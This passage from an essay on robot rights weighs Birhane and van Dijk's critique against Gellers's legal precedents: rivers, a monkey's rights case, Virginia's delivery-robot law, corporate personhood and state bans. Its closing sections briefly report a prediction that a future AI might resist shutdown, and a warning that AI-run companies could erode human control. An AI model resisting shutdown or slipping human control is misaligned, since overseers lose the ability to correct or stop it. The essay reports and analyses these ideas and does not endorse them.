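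Birhane and van Dijk are also concerned with what ethicists and institutions work on, which surveys of the public do not measure. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of seeing AI as humanlike, says the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review suggests that humanlike descriptions of AI may contribute to this by making speculative minds vivid, but says researchers have not yet established that they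 do.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes more precisely when distraction is plausible. Talk about future AI could distract people if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist, and explicitly plays down current harms. Some writing on robot rights is abstract and futuristic, but Gellers does not play down current harms. He told Byford that critics' concerns about companies releasing technology for profit at the expense of vulnerable people "should be heeded, immediately and regularly", and called for legislation to hold the companies accountable.

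The distraction claim is a plausible hypothesis about institutions, but nobody in this dispute has tested it. Birhane and van Dijk claim that the debate contributes to real harm, so it is mainly up to them to supply the evidence.

### Gellers on AI ethicists in 2023

Gellers also complained to Byford that prominent AI ethicists, among them Birhane, Pasquale, Bryson, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, want to shut down the conversation. If they succeed, he said, companies will write the laws. Birhane and van Dijk do want ethicists to spend their time on something else, but publishing that argument does not prevent anyone from replying, and Gellers did reply.

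He developed his criticism of the field in two short pieces that year. In *AI ethics discourse*, an opinion column in the journal AI & Society, Gellers (2023) called on people in the field to embrace complexity, interdisciplinarity and epistemic humility, or recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Humility is a good reason to keep studying whether machines could have moral status, but we cannot use it to decide how much effort the subject deserves compared with biased software. It also applies equally to Gellers's confidence that some robots should have rights.

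The other piece, Gellers's *Open Letter, Closed Minds* (2023), is about a different dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Several well-known AI ethicists criticised it. Gellers argued that they agreed with the letter's aims and objected mainly to the people behind it. He accused them of quibbling over the phrase "human-competitive intelligence" and of arguing ad hominem by attacking the institute's links to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. They were hostile, he wrote, because "they want the credit".

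The essay is about the letter, not robot rights, and does not mention Birhane or van Dijk. The charge of ad hominem is partly fair, since an organisation's philosophy does not show that its proposals are bad. But the critics also objected to what the letter said. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote the 2021 paper on language models known as "Stochastic Parrots", which the letter cited. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This is a serious problem because the letter's proposed pause was defined in those terms.

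Mitchell, Bender, Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major then published a joint response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the Distributed AI Research Institute. According to Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals. Its summary attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. These policy arguments resemble Birhane and van Dijk's claim about priorities.

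Gellers acknowledged the statement in an epilogue and noted its calls for transparency and participatory design. But the criticism he makes in his main text also applies to that text. When he says that the ethicists want the credit, he is explaining their position by their motives, which he infers largely from a tweet by Bender.

In another epilogue, which has more bearing on robot rights, Gellers recommends a rival open letter about the urgent need for action on manipulative AI. One of its five authors is Coeckelbergh, a leading defender of moral consideration for robots, who was therefore also campaigning about a present harm to people. A single case cannot settle whether the two causes compete, but it shows that the same person can pursue both.

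### The premises that have aged

Some of the 2020 paper's premises describe the AI of its time. Birhane and van Dijk wrote that no robot was anywhere near being a social partner, that machine learning mostly worked unseen inside mundane tools, and that the intelligent machine "remains a fantasy idea". People now hold long conversations with AI systems every day, and some regard them as companions. Questions about status have also come up in practice. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, emailed Gellers to ask about finding it legal representation. Gellers told Byford that Lemoine had misunderstood the law, because legal personhood does not depend on sentience.

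The enactive theory does not depend on the state of technology in 2020. A language model has no living body to sustain, however well it converses, so someone who accepts the theory can apply Birhane and van Dijk's argument to current models too. Bias, surveillance and badly paid labour also do not become less important as AI becomes more capable. For example, a chatbot that people confide in may collect more information about them than a vacuum cleaner that maps their floors.

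The argument about priorities partly depends on the argument about what robots are. Birhane and van Dijk say it does not matter whether their disbelief in future "true AI" proves wrong, because disbelief is still less harmful than optimism. But they count only harm to people. If the enactive theory is mistaken and some machines can suffer, disbelief could harm those machines, and the harm would grow as companies built more of them.

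## The dispute over legal precedents: rivers, companies and delivery robots

Lawmakers already give legal rights to things that are not alive, whether or not Birhane and van Dijk are right about living bodies. Gellers's precedents include Ecuador's 2008 constitution and the legal status of the Whanganui River in New Zealand and the Atrato River in Colombia. He also cites US state laws that give the rights of pedestrians to personal delivery devices, which are small robots that carry goods along pavements. His critics mostly accept that a legislature could write a similar law for other robots, but they dispute who really holds the rights in these cases and whether a robot with rights would be more like a river or a company.

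### Rivers and the people who act for them

A river cannot go to court, so each of these arrangements relies on people to act for it. Ecuador's constitution lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce the rights of nature. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a rights-holder in 2016, after illegal mining had polluted it, and ordered the government and local communities to appoint guardians. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made Te Awa Tupua a legal person as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the Whanganui River. Parliament also created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to exercise Te Awa Tupua's rights and answer for its liabilities.

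Thomas Basbøll, who blogs about academic writing, argued with Gellers and Gunkel about these precedents on Twitter in the summer of 2022. He set out his side in a series of posts ending with Inframethodology's *Robots, Rights, and Writers* (2022). He points out that the New Zealand Act does not make the watercourse itself a person. Its drafters defined Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements, and included the tribes' saying "I am the River and the River is me". Basbøll concludes that, in Western legal terms, the new person is a corporation tied to a place, much like an incorporated town. Chris Finlayson, who negotiated the settlement for the government, called it "no stranger than family trusts, or companies or incorporated societies". Gellers told Basbøll that he was disappointed with the scholarship behind the post, and Basbøll added three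 academic articles on the subject, one of which Gellers had cited in his book.

The comparison with a corporation does little to weaken Gellers's argument. If the river's personhood is as ordinary as a trust's, lawmakers could set up something similar for a robot. Basbøll himself suggests that a language model might gain an author's rights through an act of incorporation, with a human to represent it. But the comparison does undercut any suggestion that New Zealand's lawmakers found a quality in the river that robots might also have.

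Some legal theorists doubt that a river can hold rights, even if a statute says it does. Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, complains that few scholars have examined this question, and Basbøll credits him with a very similar argument about the Whanganui. A common objection is that rights protect interests, and a river has none of its own. Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, argues that this objection fails. Gellers (2025) acknowledged the disagreement in a conference paper on nature and the law. The disagreement matters for robots because the same objection applies to a robot that feels nothing. If Kurki is right, the river cases may be precedents only for organising human guardians.

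In *CELDF Response to “Can granting legal ‘personhood’ to nature stem biodiversity loss?”*, Price and Lodge object to equating personhood for ecosystems with rights of nature. They are officers of the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, an American group that campaigns for rights of nature, and they see "zero parallels" between the two. Gellers lists Ecuador, which gives rights to nature as a whole, alongside New Zealand, which created a particular legal person. Anyone who wants to extend these precedents to robots would have to say which model they mean.

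One test of whether a thing holds its own rights is whether anyone could enforce them against its owner. Ecuador's rights of nature pass this test, since a community can invoke them against a landowner, and so do some animal rights. In his exchange with Basbøll, Gellers brought up Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived with a woman in Ecuador for 18 years. The authorities moved the monkey to a zoo, where she died within weeks. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court considered at length whether anyone had violated the monkey's rights, as distinct from the woman's.

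Basbøll thought the judgment was correct, but he explained it with the philosopher Tom Regan's idea that many animals are "subjects-of-a-life", with beliefs, feelings and a welfare that matters to them. He denied that the language model GPT-3 was one. The case is therefore a good precedent for giving a non-human its own rights, but it is awkward for Gellers because, on Basbøll's explanation, those rights depend on the sort of inner property that Gellers hopes the law can do without.

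### Pedestrian rights in Virginia

The delivery-robot laws avoid that difficulty because they concern actual robots, and nobody supposes the machines have feelings. The central clause of Virginia's 2017 law, which Inframethodology quotes, provides that a personal delivery device on a pavement or crossing "shall have all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The clause applies "under the same circumstance" and subject to the section's other requirements.

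The device must be for carrying property, travel mainly on pavements and crossings, and weigh no more than 500 pounds without its cargo. It may navigate with or without a person actively controlling it. Drivers have the same duties towards it on a crossing as they have towards a pedestrian. The central clause only treats the robot like everyone else on the pavement, so it does not settle who should give way when a robot meets a wheelchair user such as Emily Ackerman.

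Virginia places the costs on the operator, who must carry at least $100,000 of general liability insurance and mark each device with a number and a clearly visible means of identifying the operator. Anyone who uses a device to commit a crime is criminally liable. An operator is a company or agent that controls or monitors the device's navigation. Customers who order deliveries and businesses that only dispatch the robot are not operators.

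Basbøll argues from these provisions that the operator holds the right. He draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an early 20th-century American jurist, for whom one party has a right in the strict sense only when another owes it a duty. When a car must yield to a bicycle, the driver owes the duty and the rider holds the right, and nobody thinks either machine is involved in the legal relationship. In the same way, Basbøll says, a driver who runs over a delivery robot wrongs the company that operates it. He compares the robot to a plank that somebody carries along the street. If the plank hits a passer-by, the person carrying it is responsible.

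Basbøll also found that Virginia's legislators used similar wording for electric bicycles, giving "an electric power-assisted bicycle or an operator" the rights and duties of "a bicycle or the operator of a bicycle". Read literally, this would mean ordinary bicycles have rights. He takes it as shorthand for the rights of riders, and reads the robot clause the same way.

Gunkel did not accept this. After corresponding privately, he and Basbøll agreed on how to state their disagreement. On Gunkel's reading, the device itself has a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities, and legal relations exist between drivers and robots just as they do between drivers and people, while on Basbøll's reading the relations are between drivers and operators. But Gunkel had also written that Virginia's legislators were not trying to settle the moral standing of robots. According to Basbøll, Gunkel and Gellers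 had been more direct on Twitter, where they cited the law to show that "we already have robots with legal rights". By late August, Basbøll had the impression that neither of them wanted to claim this in any straightforward sense.

The wording favours Gunkel, since the clause names the device and not the operator, but the rest of the section favours Basbøll. A robot cannot pay damages or go to prison, and Virginia's law does not assume that it can. If the robot's "responsibilities" are the operator's, it is hard to see why its "rights" should be any different. Basbøll goes too far, though, when he calls it obvious nonsense to treat a vehicle as a legal subject. Under admiralty law, a creditor can sue a ship by name, and a court can have the ship sold to pay the debt. A legislature could allow similar suits against delivery robots, but Virginia's chose to require the operator to carry insurance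 instead.

A court could in principle settle the matter, and Basbøll predicts that a judge would immediately dismiss a suit on a robot's behalf. The ownership test also counts against robot rights, because the right to use a crossing protects a delivery robot from other road users but not from an operator who neglects or scraps it. Gellers can still use the law to show that legislators find it convenient to write about robots as rights-holders, but it is weak evidence that any robot has a right in the sense that Estrellita may have had one.

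### Companies and liability

If the Virginia law benefits a company, company law may be the more worrying precedent. Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant were the first of Gellers's critics to press this point, in 2017, when the European Parliament was discussing electronic personhood. They accepted that legislators could make robots legal persons, but thought it would be unnecessary and would cause legal trouble. People could arrange for a robot to be liable for harm they had caused. A robot could also violate someone's rights and leave the victim with no one to hold to account, since it would have no reason to fear punishment and no assets unless someone had given it some.

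Jacob Turner, a British barrister whom Gellers cites, takes a more favourable view of the same effect. In *Robot Rules* (2018), he argues that legal personality for AI could act as a firewall between people and harm they could not have foreseen. Bryson and her co-authors want the makers of a machine to worry about what it might do, but Turner fears that without a firewall, too much worry might make companies hesitate to release useful products.

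Turner has identified a real problem, but personhood does not solve it by itself. Somebody must bear the loss when a robot causes unforeseeable injury. If the robot is liable and has no money, the injured person bears it. If legislators require an insurance policy or a compensation fund, the policy or fund pays the victim, and the robot's personhood adds little. Virginia's delivery robot operators already work under a rule of this kind.

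The history of limited companies suggests that the worry about shields is realistic. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, which encourages investment but also lets them pass some risks to other people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality and superintelligence, notes that corporate law already struggles with this problem and warns that AI persons could let "human actors … hide behind synthetic fronts". Courts can sometimes disregard a company's separate personality and hold its owners liable. They could presumably do the same with robots, though victims would have to pay for the litigation.

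In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane and van Dijk, joined by the law professor Pasquale, extend this objection from liability to political power. They argue that people should compare robot rights with corporate rights, not human rights. In their view, the most important effect of corporate rights has been to strengthen capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. A well-known American example of what they mean is *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' independent spending in elections. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale fear that companies could program their technology "to claim rights to be left alone by the state".

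Birhane and colleagues also argue that rights are more dangerous than other legal benefits. Legislators normally weigh one group's wishes against another's and can change their minds when new evidence arrives. Courts cut that debate short, they say, when they recognise a right. Their example is gun ownership in the United States, where they think the Supreme Court has put the rights of gun owners above public safety. The example supports their warning about courts, but because the rights belong to people and not to guns, it also shows that a dangerous technology can gain strong legal protection without anyone treating it as a person.

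This argument works best against constitutional rights. Virginia's legislature gave delivery robots their pedestrian rights by statute, and it can amend or repeal that statute if the robots become a nuisance, but it cannot amend or repeal a right that the Supreme Court finds in the US Constitution. Gellers could therefore accept much of the 2024 paper and still defend narrow statutory rights for some robots. But such rights are modest, and the environmental precedents he cites include a constitution. He appears not to have published a reply to the paper.

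The river cases offer Gellers a possible answer. An independent office exercises Te Awa Tupua's rights and can use them to obstruct a company. An independent guardian might do the same with a robot's rights. Birhane and colleagues could reply that robots, unlike rivers, are products. A company that disliked its robots' guardian could lobby for a different one, or build robots that asked for exactly what the company wanted.

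Bryson makes a similar point about manufacture in a blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026). Anything that people can make and quickly copy, she writes, would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. For example, if each robot could make a limited donation to a political campaign, a company could get round the limit by building more robots. Rivers do not pose this problem because nobody can quickly make more of them.

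### How far the analogies carry

These disputes are partly about how legal argument works. The essay *Tool or Colleague?* observes that people argue for AI personhood on the same "formal track" as for trees, companies and animals, presenting it as one more step in a long expansion of rights. Extending rights in this way can lead to results that nobody chose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) notes that American law develops by analogy and warns that the rights of corporations could give a court a plausible basis for recognising AI persons.

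There is some evidence that the analogies persuade the public. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), by Lima and colleagues, reports an experiment that asked 1,270 online participants about 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might hold. Most participants opposed most of the rights, although they favoured protection from cruel treatment. The researchers then gave some participants information about non-human entities that already hold rights, and gave others statements correcting common misconceptions about the proposal. Both made people more favourable.

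This was probably a reasonable change of mind for some participants, who had opposed robot rights because they thought only humans could have legal rights and then learned that this was false. But the experiment does not show that a robot resembles a river or a company in the respects that matter. Misleading comparisons also persuade people, and participants who read about a river's legal status were not considering who would control a robot's rights or pay for its mistakes. Birhane and colleagues could cite the result as support for their fear that talk of robot rights will make it easier to pass laws granting them.

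### Bans, machine companies and off-switches

Some American legislators have noticed the same analogies and rejected them all. In 2022 Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects in a single sentence. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, all of which still recognize companies as legal persons.

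The bans support Gellers's claim that robots, animals and rivers belong in one discussion, although the legislators drew the opposite conclusion from it. They also show that his legal argument can be used to justify refusing personhood. If lawmakers may create a legal person for practical reasons, without first finding a morally significant property, they may also refuse to create one for practical reasons. Gellers would have to rely on his environmental ethic, not on precedent, to call Idaho's law unjust.

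A ban on AI personhood may also leave AI agents another way to gain rights. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is exploring a type of single-member company that an AI agent would run entirely. The agent would not be a person, but in practice it would have a company's rights. They see such companies as a step towards the loss of human control they warn against. They therefore recommend that a human control every AI system, and that developers register their systems and make the systems' decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. These measures would meet much of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's objection.

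Others want the law to go further in the opposite direction. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* treats basic private-law rights for advanced AI as the foundation for any later regulation of it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and reassemble to solve particular problems. This is close to Gellers's interest in particular rights for particular robots. But Leibo and his three co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and Birhane and colleagues would want to know whose problems the new bundles would solve.

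In Alexander and Simon's legal analysis, a state's power over an AI with legal personhood would depend on which kind of person the AI was. A state creates a company and may dissolve it, so a company run by an AI already has the equivalent of an off-switch. But the state recognises the fundamental rights of a natural person, such as a human being, without creating them, and so cannot revoke them. Alexander and Simon think an AI should qualify as a natural person only if it meets at least some demanding criteria, of which sentience and the capacity for self-governance are the usual examples. They do not think that current language models qualify.

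Alexander and Simon argue that even an AI that did qualify for rights could have a reversible off-switch, because courts already allow quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial, which restrict the liberty of people with full rights in order to protect others. Alexander and Simon add that an AI with rights might cooperate with a shutdown that it would otherwise resist, though this is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist.

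Their distinction limits what Gellers can conclude from his precedents. Lawmakers gave legal status to companies, Te Awa Tupua and delivery robots because they found it useful, and other lawmakers could take it away. Natural personhood would be more secure, but to qualify, an AI would need properties that Gellers thinks nobody can reliably define or detect.
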